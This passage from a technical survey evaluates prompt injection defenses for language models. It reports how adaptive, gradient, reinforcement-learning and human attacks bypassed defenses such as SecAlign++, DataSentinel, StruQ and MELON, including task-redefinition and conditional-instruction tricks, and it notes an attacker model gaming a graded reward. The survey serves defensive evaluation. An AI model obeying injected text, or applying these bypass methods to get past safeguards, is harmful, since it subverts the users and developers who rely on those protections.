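| PromptGuard | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PIGuard | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

PISanitizer has the lowest Combined ASR of any defense that leaves the system usable, but against the Strategy attack it is little better than no defense. PromptGuard and PromptArmor also stop very few Strategy attacks.

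The average ASRs for DataFilter and DataSentinel are misleading because ASRs are much lower on long documents, where DataSentinel blocks many clean contexts and DataFilter probably drops much of the text along with the injection. On short contexts, where both defenses keep nearly all of their clean utility, the Strategy ASR is 0.96 for DataFilter and 0.82 for DataSentinel. These short-context ASRs are more useful for deciding whether to rely on either defense.

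SecAlign++ resists the attack best among the defenses that still answer most questions, but it lowers clean utility (0.58 against 0.74). Its Strategy ASR is much higher on the summarization tasks GovReport (0.42) and MultiNews (0.44) than on SQuAD v2 (0.09) and the long version of HotpotQA (0.02).

#### Where Strategy does worse than Direct

With DataFilter, the Strategy attack has a lower ASR than the Direct attack on four of the six long-document datasets. Three of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but on GovReport the ASR is 0.11 for Strategy and 0.28 for Direct, with 100 cases each.

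This shows a gap in the attack. All ten strategies disguise the injected task, but a real attacker would use a bare instruction if it worked. Testers can fix this by trying the Direct and Combined texts before phase 1, which adds only two queries. The ASR of the whole procedure could then fall below a static ASR only through random variation in the answers.

#### Utility figures to avoid

PIArena also reports utility under the Strategy attack, but the figures for long documents look wrong. On all six datasets, this utility is exactly 0.0 for the undefended model and all four defenses for which PIArena reports it. On the long version of HotpotQA, SecAlign++ has a clean utility of 0.47 and a Strategy ASR of only 0.02, so the model rarely did the injected task. A fall in utility to zero would mean that nearly every failed attack had still ruined the answer. Missing measurements or a scoring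 error seem more likely.

Geng and colleagues prominently report that SecAlign++ has only 45% utility under the Strategy attack, but that average includes these six zeros. On the other seven datasets, its utility averages 0.83 under the attack and 0.77 without it. Anyone who needs the long-document figures should recompute them with the released code and compare them with the tables in the July 2026 ACL proceedings. The problem may not affect the ASRs, which come from a different scoring step.

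### Comparison with PAIR and TAP

PAIR and TAP are older attacks that also use a language model to revise prompts. In PAIR, the attacker model refines its prompt after each reply from the target. TAP searches a tree in which one prompt can lead to several revised versions. Both were designed for jailbreaking, so Geng and colleagues changed the goal to prompt injection and ran both on SQuAD v2. (Their text names Dolly as the dataset, but the Strategy results are identical to those for SQuAD v2.) The table also includes the Direct attack on the same dataset.

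| Defense | Direct | PAIR | TAP | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PISanitizer | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| DataFilter | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| PromptArmor | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| DataSentinel | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| PromptGuard | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
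| PIGuard | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Strategy has a higher ASR than PAIR and TAP against every defense except Attention Tracker, which blocks all three attacks. The difference is largest for PISanitizer, whose ASR is 0.05 under both older attacks and 0.85 under Strategy. A developer who had tested PISanitizer only with PAIR and TAP could have claimed it was robust to two adaptive attacks.

Part of Strategy's lead may come from the weak performance of PAIR and TAP. Against most of the defenses, they do about as well as the bare instruction in the Direct column. They do clearly better only against PromptGuard and, in PAIR's case, DataSentinel. An attack that revises its text after failures should gain more than that if its revisions help at all. Feedback may be of little use without good strategies to start from, or the adapted versions of PAIR and TAP may have been weak, because changing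 the goal may not be enough to turn a jailbreaking tool into a good prompt injection tool. The comparison also gives no query counts, so Strategy may have had more attempts.

Outperforming someone else's adaptive attack is weak evidence that an attack is strong. An optimizing attacker built by Kurakin and colleagues broke 6 of 80 AI agent scenarios with 25 queries to the target model. Their open-source baseline broke a third as many and did not seem to improve with a different number of turns. But 6 of 80 is still not a strong result in absolute terms.

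### Better wording, more attempts or feedback

A higher ASR under Strategy than under Direct could have three causes. The ten strategies may produce better text than a bare instruction. The attack also gets many attempts per case, while a static attack gets one. In phase 2, feedback from the defense may lead to better revisions.

Extra attempts can greatly increase the ASR even if the attack uses no feedback. If each of ten candidates has a 20% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An attack could thus reach an ASR of 0.89 with text that usually fails. Real outcomes are probably correlated, because a passage that is hard to attack with one disguise is likely to be hard to attack with another, so the gain would be smaller. Each extra attempt also adds a chance that the judge mistakenly counts a failure as a success.

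Geng and colleagues do not report a run of phase 1 alone, so their results don't separate these effects directly. But if the first iteration is phase 1, the iteration counts give some indication.

The calculation for PISanitizer goes as follows. The 200 Dolly cases took 300 iterations in total, which is 100 more than one per case. An ASR of 0.93 means that 14 cases failed. Since the limit is at least five iterations, each failed case used at least four extra ones, or 56 altogether. That leaves at most 44 extra iterations for the 186 successful cases, so at least 142 of them must have succeeded in the first iteration. This is 71% of all the cases. The same calculation for the other defenses gives these minimums:

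| Defense | Average iterations | Direct ASR | Strategy ASR | Least share won in iteration 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 1.015 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PromptGuard | 1.040 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| DataFilter | 1.135 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| PISanitizer | 1.500 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| PIGuard | 1.870 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DataSentinel | 1.930 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| SecAlign++ | 4.555 | 0.03 | 0.30 | No useful minimum |

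The first iteration accounts for almost all of the increase from 0.26 to 1.00 against PromptGuard, most of the increase against PISanitizer, and at least half of the increase against PIGuard. For these defenses, the wording and the number of attempts seem to be the main causes, and feedback adds less. This fits the results for PAIR and TAP, which had feedback but not the ten strategies.

For DataSentinel, the minimum of 0.55 is hardly above the Direct ASR, so feedback could account for nearly all of the increase or very little of it. The role of feedback is even less clear for SecAlign++. If the limit is six iterations, its successful cases took an average of 1.2 iterations, and feedback hardly mattered. If the limit is five, they took an average of 3.5, and most of the successes probably depended on phase 2.

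PromptGuard appears to fail against ten prewritten disguises, before the attacker has reacted to anything. This undercuts the usual lesson from PIArena, that defenses fail once an attacker can react to them. It also makes the weakness more serious, since an attacker who can never query the system could try the same disguises. A static test with better templates would therefore have exposed much of the weakness.

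#### An experiment to separate them

A tester can measure the three effects by running several versions of the attack on the same cases, with the same attacker model:

1. One candidate from each strategy, with every result recorded even after a success. The ASR of each strategy on its own, compared with the Direct ASR, shows the effect of wording.
2. Phase 1 alone with 100 queries, ten for each strategy. The increase over a single candidate shows the effect of more attempts.
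3. Ten queries in phase 1 and up to 90 in phase 2, with the real feedback.
4. The same as version 3, but with the instruction to be subtler or more forceful chosen at random.

Version 3 has to outperform both version 2 and version 4 to show that feedback helps. If it outperforms only version 2, the reason may be that revising old text works better than writing new text, regardless of how the defense responded. Version 1 also shows developers which kinds of disguise their defense misses, which a single Strategy ASR can't show because the attack stops at the first success.

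Kurakin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on part of their own attack. Their attacker has a database of strategies, and they compared ways of setting it up. Updating the database during the evaluation helped, because the attacker could use what it had learned from earlier cases on later ones. Strategy uses the same ten strategies throughout. A real attacker who discovered that false updates got past PIGuard would start with those next time, so adding some learning across cases would be reasonable. The ASR would then depend on the order and number of the cases, which the tester would have to report.

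### Adapting without knowing how the defense works

The literature calls an attack adaptive if it adapts to a defense through feedback, as Strategy does, or through knowledge of the defense's mechanism. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines adaptive attacks as those in which the attacker observes the outcome of each attempt against the deployed defense and revises the injection. In its tests on AI agents, PIGuard, Meta SecAlign and the agent defense MELON had low ASRs under static attacks but ASRs of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. For defenses that restrict an agent's actions, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test in which the attacker also knows the defense's policy.

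Only phase 2 of Strategy is adaptive by the feedback definition. The ten strategies are the same for every defense, and phase 1 uses the defense's responses only to decide when to stop. Phase 2 differs between defenses because their responses differ, but the attacker model still gets one of three general instructions.

This generality is useful in a benchmark. The same code runs against any defense that can return an answer, so no defense gets a lower ASR merely because the tester understood it less well. Many real attackers also have only feedback to work with, often less than PIArena provides, and they rarely know the user's exact question. To represent the kettle reviewer, a tester could give the attacker model a guessed question while it writes the text, then test the text on several real questions.

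However, general feedback can send the attack in the wrong direction. SecAlign++ is probably the best example. It has no filter, so every failed injection counts as ignored, and PIArena always prompts the attacker model to make the text more forceful. But developers train SecAlign++ specifically to ignore instructions in documents, and more forceful wording makes the text look more like the instructions in that training. An attacker who knew about the training might try a plain statement of fact instead. The Strategy ASR of 0.21 may therefore be low partly because the phase 2 feedback is wrong for this defense. A gradient attack, which does use the model's internals, had about twice Strategy's ASR against SecAlign++ on MultiNews.

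The same feedback is much better suited to attacking PISanitizer. When PISanitizer deletes an injection for attracting too much attention, PIArena tells the attacker model to be subtler, which is also what an attacker who knew the mechanism would try. The attacker model can move toward text that sounds like fact without learning that attention is involved.

The Strategy attack is not designed to get past DataSentinel's secret-key check, but it may sometimes do so by accident. The detector that has to repeat the key never sees the user's question, so it may miss an injection tied to that question. Several of the ten strategies produce such injections, which may be why DataSentinel's ASR on short contexts is higher under Strategy than under Direct. An attack designed for DataSentinel would test each draft against a local copy of the detector and keep only drafts for which the detector still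 repeats the key.

So a low ASR under Strategy is good evidence that a defense resists these ten disguises and some general revisions of them. It is much weaker evidence that the defense resists an attacker who has read the paper describing it. Where code or model weights are public, a tester should add at least one attack built around the defense's mechanism and give it as many queries as Strategy gets.

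The ten strategies are now public too, which may help newer defenses do better against them. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) cites an ASR of 1% to 6% under the Strategy attack for a defense called WARD, whose developers did not name the base model. WARD may be far more robust than the eight defenses in PIArena, but judging that requires its clean utility, since Attention Tracker's ASR is also about 1% because it rejects most clean contexts. Comparing WARD's ASR with PISanitizer's 0.86 would also require the same base model, attacker model, N and K.

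Developers can train a defense on text written with the ten strategies, just as they can with the Combined template, so a tester should add a few new strategies that the developers have not seen.

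## Gradient, learned and human attacks

The Strategy attack uses only the defended system's responses, and it starts from scratch on every case. Gradient attacks also use the model's internal probabilities, which show whether a failed attempt came closer to success. Learned attacks come from a model trained on many cases, which can apply what worked on one document to another. Human attackers can try things that are not on any list of strategies. Some defenses work well against one of these families but fail against another, so a tester needs to know what each family can find and what access it requires.

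### Gradient search

The standard gradient attack is GCG, the token-swapping search that also supplied attacks for DataSentinel's training. The attacker first chooses an exact output, such as an answer that opens by naming a certain website. GCG then looks for a string s that makes this output as likely as possible when it appears next to the injected task:

min_s { −log p_g( y_s | I_t ⊕ C′(s) ) }

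Here y_s is the chosen output, C′(s) is the context containing the injected task and the string, and p_g is the probability the model assigns to that output.

At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the tokens in s, which gives a rough estimate of which replacements would lower the loss. The estimate is often wrong because a gradient describes small continuous changes, while replacing a token is a discrete change. The attack therefore measures the actual loss for several hundred replacements and keeps the best one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) gives the original settings as 500 steps with 512 queries per step, or 256,000 queries to produce one 20-token string.

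Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so only the developer can run GCG on a closed model. The kettle reviewer could run it on the shop's assistant only if the assistant used an open model.

Geng and colleagues tried GCG on the 100 cases from MultiNews, where the user asks for a summary of news articles. The table compares GCG with the other attacks on the same dataset.

| Defense | Direct | Combined | GCG | Strategy |
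|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| PISanitizer | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| DataFilter | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| PromptArmor | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| DataSentinel | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| PromptGuard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PIGuard | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

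Geng and colleagues conclude that Strategy outperforms white-box attacks, which use the model's internals. That is true for six of the eight defenses but not for SecAlign++, where GCG succeeded almost twice as often as Strategy. PIGuard and DataFilter therefore rank far above SecAlign++ when tested with GCG alone, but below it when tested with Strategy alone.

SecAlign++ has no filter to stop strange text from reaching the model. Its training makes the model less likely to follow text that reads like an instruction, but GCG's string doesn't have to read like an instruction or even make sense. GCG can also improve its string while the model is still ignoring the injection, because the loss measures small gains that don't show up in the answer. In the same situation, the only feedback Strategy's attacker model receives is that the attempt failed.

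The other GCG results are surprisingly poor, since a search that adds text to an injected task should do at least as well as the task alone. GCG did worse than the bare instruction on the undefended model (0.63 against 0.80) and against every defense except SecAlign++ and Attention Tracker. This may be because GCG maximizes the probability of one exact output, while the judge scores whether the model did the injected task. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on training attacker models, describes a similar mismatch in AI agents, where a model can become more likely to sound compliant without becoming more likely to call the right tool.

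The 0.02 for PIGuard also needs careful interpretation. GCG strings usually look like nonsense, which a classifier can easily flag. An attack that took PIGuard into account would have avoided such text, so Geng and colleagues probably optimized the strings against the backend model alone. If so, the figure shows that PIGuard detects ordinary GCG text, but it is weak evidence of how PIGuard would handle a gradient attack on itself. Such an attack is possible because PIGuard is a neural network too, and an attacker with its weights can add its output to the loss. Nasr and colleagues point out that attackers on image classifiers learned years ago to fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

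Gradient attacks may also be less effective on larger and more recent models. Kurakin and colleagues credit this finding to Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), and *Learning to Inject* cites the same group for the limited success of jailbreak methods adapted to prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on ordinary text. The result on SecAlign++ is still a good reason to run GCG on fine-tuned open models, at least small ones, but a low ASR under GCG is not good evidence that a defense is secure.

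### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A learned attacker is a language model trained to write injected prompts. For each training case, it writes a group of drafts. The training software inserts each draft into the context and runs the defended system, and a judge decides whether the model did the injected task. A draft gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write drafts like those that scored above their group's average.

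Two such attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, use an algorithm called GRPO, which measures how far draft i beat the average by its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_r

Here r_i is the draft's reward, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the attacker model writes ten drafts for the kettle page and one works. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful draft has an advantage of 3 and each failed one has about −0.33. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from the case. Against a strong defense, this happens in most groups at first.

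According to *PISmith*, scarce successes also lead the attacker model to keep repeating the few drafts that worked, so its drafts grow more alike and it stops discovering anything new. RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) trains against an undefended model and a defended one together so that some drafts always succeed. PISmith trains only against the defended system. While successes are rare, it rewards the attacker model for varied output and multiplies the advantage of each successful draft, for example by a factor of up to five.

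PISmith attacked SecAlign++ with and without its two changes to GRPO and measured the average success rate of a single injected prompt across PIArena's 13 datasets. Plain GRPO reached 0.05, barely above the Direct attack's 0.04. Adding only the larger advantages gave 0.09, adding only the reward for variety gave 0.57, and using both gave 0.87. A tester who trained only the plain version could have mistakenly concluded that the defense withstood attacks trained with reinforcement learning.

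The table shows results for the three RAG datasets, two of the long-document datasets, and the average. For RL-Hammer and PISmith, it gives the ASR with one attempt and with ten.

| Dataset | Strategy | RL-Hammer, 1 | RL-Hammer, 10 | PISmith, 1 | PISmith, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
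| HotpotQA, long | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| MultiNews | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Average of 13 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The *PISmith* paper calls the model Meta-SecAlign-8B, but all 39 of its Direct, Combined and Strategy figures match PIArena's for SecAlign++. The four researchers also worked on PIArena and probably reused those figures. They scored their own attack with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, which may explain a little of the gap between 0.21 and 0.87.

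SecAlign++ looked like the strongest usable defense under the Strategy attack. PISmith breaks it in nearly every case and, without using gradients, reaches a single-attempt ASR of 0.86 on MultiNews, equal to GCG's ASR. So Strategy scored low because its search was limited, and an attacker can do better without the model's weights.

PISmith was trained on only 100 short-context question-answering cases, all from Dolly, but also worked on code, government reports and long collections of passages. RL-Hammer, trained on the same cases, transferred much less well to long documents. Training PISmith on 300 cases from three datasets raised its single-attempt average from 0.87 to 0.99. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the datasets, since all three were also in the test.

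Learned attacks change which attackers a tester should worry about. Strategy needs the defense's response to every attempt on every case, which a shop might notice. A learned attacker needs many responses during training but none afterwards. If the shop uses a public defense on an open model, someone could train an attacker at home and then post a single review. (PISmith's attacker model does read the user's question and the context, so the reviewer would have to guess both.)

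#### Low diversity

Kurakin and colleagues note that the attacks found by this method tend to be very similar to one another. RL-Hammer's results on NQ suggest the same. One attempt succeeded 44% of the time, and ten attempts raised the ASR only to 54%, whereas ten independent attempts would have broken nearly every case. Some cases are no doubt harder than others, but none were unbreakable, since PISmith broke them all within ten attempts.

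A learned attack provides limited evidence about a defense because it may find one weakness and exploit it everywhere, leaving others untested. If developers then train the defense on that attacker's output, replaying the old prompts would only be another static test. The tester should instead train a new attacker against the updated defense, preferably several with different random seeds.

GPT-Red, by Wallace and colleagues (2026), builds this cycle into the development of the defense. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as a form of self-play, in which the attacker model is used to make the defending model more robust. This is a sensible use of an attacker, but evaluating the resulting model then requires attacks from another source.

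#### Results on agents

The same methods work on AI agents. On InjecAgent, static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5-nano, and Strategy's ASR was 0.18. RL-Hammer reached 0.86 with one attempt and PISmith 0.95. On AgentDojo, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's action with the right details, PISmith's single-attempt ASR against the same model was 0.24. Adding a second source of training tasks raised it to 0.52, so much of the model's apparent robustness in the first result was due to PISmith's narrow training data.

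*Learning to Inject* reports that its learned attacker, AutoInject, reached an ASR of 21.88% against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, on which template attacks failed completely. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against the same model with a different kind of search. The tests may differ in other ways, but a claim that a defense "resists adaptive attacks" could be based on either number.

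### Twelve defenses, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tried to break 12 published defenses. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other 10 target prompt injection. Spotlighting and the sandwich defense change the prompt, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign fine-tune the model. PromptGuard, PIGuard, ProtectAI's classifier and Google's Model Armor are detectors. DataSentinel and the agent defense MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

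Nasr and colleagues describe every adaptive attack as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the search. They used four versions, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, a search run by a language model, and people. For each defense, they chose the versions they thought most likely to work. They used the gradient attack, GCG, only on RPO, so the paper provides no evidence about gradient attacks on prompt injection defenses.

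The search attack was the main method used for prompt injection. It keeps a pool of injected prompts and repeatedly has Gemini 2.5 Pro improve some of them, using the target's responses. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10. These grades guide the search even before any attempt succeeds, guidance that plain GRPO lacks. The pool also reserves places for prompts of different lengths and styles so that one early success can't displace all the others. Each scenario allowed up to 800 queries, though progress usually stopped after 100 to 200. Against detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score, which a customer of the shop would never see.

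The table shows the results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The static attack is AgentDojo's own template.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Llama 3.3 70B, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwich | 21% | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 94% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 99% | 75% |
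| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 61% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 82% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 95% | 71% |

Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, with no other defense, went from 5% under the static template to 96% under the search.

The static ASR on GPT-5 Mini was 0% in every row, including the one with no defense. A developer who tested any of these defenses on GPT-5 Mini with the template could have reported a perfect score that had nothing to do with the defense. Under the search, the undefended model's ASR was 75%, which is high enough to measure whether a defense lowers it.

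PIGuard helps somewhat. It has the lowest ASR under search on two of the three models and nearly the lowest on the third. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%, whereas on PIArena it barely reduced utility. Spotlighting's 47% on GPT-5 Mini is harder to believe, since it had no effect on the other two models. Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario and mention that results vary a lot between runs, so this figure may be partly luck. They also think more attempts would break GPT-5 Mini more often, which is plausible but untested.

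#### DataSentinel and StruQ

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack the two remaining prompt injection defenses, StruQ and DataSentinel. The attacker model had 32 sessions per case, with five tries per session and feedback after each try. It also received the methodology section of the paper describing the defense. Its reward was graded by how likely the target model was to produce the attacker's text and, for DataSentinel, also by how likely the detector was to repeat its secret key.

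The attack succeeded on StruQ in every case tested, most often with text that imitated instructions from the system's developer. It also bypassed DataSentinel every time. In the DataSentinel tests, the user asked for one classification task and the attacker tried to substitute another, such as spam detection in place of sentiment analysis. The attacker model learned to redefine the user's task so that the attacker's task looked like a way to do it. The hijacked model was more than 80% accurate on the attacker's task, about as accurate as without a defense.

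DataSentinel's results thus varied considerably with the attack. GCG never broke it on MultiNews, its developers' own adaptive attacks mostly failed, Strategy had an average ASR of 0.45, and an attacker that had read the paper and could see the detector's probabilities always succeeded. A kettle reviewer would not have that access to a shop's private detector, but anyone could have it with a public copy. The idea of redefining the task is also easy to reuse once someone has found it.

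A graded reward gives the attacker more to learn from than success or failure alone, but the attacker may learn to raise the score without getting the model to do the injected task. In the StruQ experiment, the attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model more likely to echo it. The repetition raised the score but didn't measure how well the defense worked. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand.

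#### How far the result reaches

The "twelve out of twelve" result excludes defenses such as CaMeL, which plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out, and the attack would necessarily have failed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They say these defenses suit only a limited set of tasks, but the omission still narrows what the result shows. They also warn that their figures are not comparable across defenses, since they mostly followed the test in each defense's original paper, though the AgentDojo rows above do share the same scenarios.

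*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) supports the main finding, reporting an ASR above 50% against each of the eight defenses it tested. However, Kurakin and colleagues consider earlier attacks driven by language models, including those of Nasr and colleagues, mostly saturated, meaning that current frontier models largely resist them. Testing with current adaptive attacks therefore still matters, because a test with last year's attack can mislead in the same way as one with an old template.

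### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo. Participants wrote text for the agent to find in a tool's output and watched its reasoning and tool calls. They didn't know whether a defense was present. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so participants kept refining entries that already worked.

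Participants broke every challenge. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on the sandwich defense and 69 on MELON. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios also used to test the search attack, which succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people tried each scenario and the search had one run. It is fairer to compare the search with the three people who each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. So the advantage of a competition may come less from human ingenuity in general than from having many people try different attacks, a few of them very skilled. A company that asks one employee to attack its assistant for an afternoon will not get the same result.

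Success rates per submission from such contests are almost useless for judging a defense. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Success rates on several models were also higher with ProtectAI's classifier and with Spotlighting, but the defenses probably didn't cause these increases. Participants may have reused text that had worked on the undefended version, and the rate also depends on how many beginners took part and how many people submitted the same text repeatedly. The email contest, LLMail-Inject, has the same problem. Better measures are whether anyone succeeded and how many attempts it took.

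Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a larger effort of this type, the Gray Swan arena for indirect prompt injection, a public competition in which people attacked frontier models through an interactive interface. Kurakin and colleagues say the participants consistently found ways past the models' defenses. The replayed attacks that now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models come from this arena. That low rate doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could spend a month attacking the newer models.

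Human attackers need the least technical access of any attack family, only a working system and a way to see what it does. They are also slow and expensive, and nobody can rerun them after each update. It makes sense to use people near the end of an evaluation, on defenses that automated attacks failed to break, and to tell them how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues recommend this disclosure, although their own contestants did not have those details.

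### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to work out how each defense functions and tune the attack to it. Their paper was about image classifiers, for which strong general-purpose attacks already existed. If they are right, a platform like PIArena, which runs the same code on every defense, can never provide a fully adaptive test.

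Much of the recent evidence supports them. GCG and Strategy are both general attacks, but testing with only one gives a badly wrong estimate of defenses that the other breaks. Nasr and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Carlini, automated the search but chose the method for each defense themselves and wrote separate scoring rules for their reinforcement learning. They call automated evaluation effective but not robust, meaning that a defense has to survive it but might still be weak if it does. The search persistently tried and combined published tricks, and they noticed no completely new strategy in what it found.

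The best evidence on the other side comes from attacks on MELON, a defense that runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. MELON flags any tool call the agent makes in both runs, since that call must have come from the documents. The search attack had no information about this mechanism and still reached an ASR of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its injected prompts happened to work only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the search's language model a description of how MELON works. It quickly produced instructions that apply only when the user's real request is present, and the ASR rose to 95%. The language model had worked out how to exploit the mechanism from a description, a step that Tramèr and colleagues reserved for a human.

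Automated attackers have also improved since then. The agent swarm built by Kurakin and colleagues still succeeds against models that replayed human attacks almost never break, and it does better when a more capable model runs it. This doesn't prove that the swarm beats people, because it could make new attempts against each target while the human attacks were only replayed. But it suggests that the quality of an automated test now depends heavily on the attacking model, and that a result from an attacker like PIArena's 4-billion-parameter model will soon be out of date.

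The claim from 2020 therefore seems too strong for language models. Software can now search for an attack and, given a description of a defense, at least sometimes adapt the attack to it. People still have to supply the description, decide what counts as progress and check that the successes are real. For a defense like PIGuard, an evaluator could give the attacker model the paper and the classifier's score, and start the search from whatever a person found in a few hours of trying to break the defense by hand.

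## Setting budgets, feedback and the success judge

An adaptive attack usually succeeds more often with more tries, a stronger model writing the text, or more detailed feedback on what the defense did. A lenient judge also raises its measured attack success rate (ASR). Readers need to know all four conditions to interpret that rate.

### ASR after k attempts

In an adaptive attack, the tester should number the queries for each case and record which one succeeded first. If t_i is that number for case i and n is the number of cases, the ASR after k attempts is

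ASR@k = (number of cases with t_i ≤ k) / n

Suppose the shop tests 100 cases, and the attack breaks 8 on the first query, 12 more by the tenth and another 15 by the hundredth. Then ASR@1 is 0.08, ASR@10 is 0.20 and ASR@100 is 0.35. One run gives ASR@k for every k up to the query limit.

Kurakin and colleagues report the complement, the share of cases that resist all of the first k attempts. Their swarm puts 16 AI agents on each case, in teams of two that share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent may query the target 20 times, for a budget of 320 queries per case. The 100 cases involve tool use, not RAG. The table shows how many cases resisted the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

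| Target model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |

Against Argon, the attack broke 13 cases with the first 150 queries and 21 more with the next 170. It had not slowed down, so it would probably have broken more with a larger budget. The shared notes may have kept it from slowing, since later queries can build on earlier ones.

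*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used much smaller budgets. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, 11 of them indirect injections, and none involves retrieval. In each contest, an attacker model gets up to 15 rounds against a target that starts each round with no memory of the last. Three models served as both attackers and targets, and each was the target in 315 contests.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
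|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Jain and colleagues put the range after 15 rounds at 8.3% to 19.0%. Revised scoring probably explains the difference.)

Two of the three models would have looked perfect in a one-round test. Opus has a higher ASR than GPT-5.4 at ten rounds and a lower one at 15, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator could therefore favor either model by choosing the cutoff.

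The best way to report such results is a graph of ASR@k against k, preferably with k on a logarithmic scale. It should have one line for each attack on the defended system and another for the same attack with no defense. Direct and Combined appear as single points at k = 1. If a line is still rising at the right edge, as it was for Jain and colleagues, the final ASR depends on where the tester stopped.

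A defense can withstand many rounds of attack and still break later. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an attacker model send a chatbot ten messages per round to try to extract secrets from its instructions. After 25 rounds, no defense that relied on the chatbot's model had broken completely, though all had leaked something. Five of them later broke, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. Each time, the attack's scores stayed near zero for a long stretch and then jumped suddenly. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the exact rounds probably depended heavily on luck, but a tester who stopped at 250 messages would have missed all five breaks.

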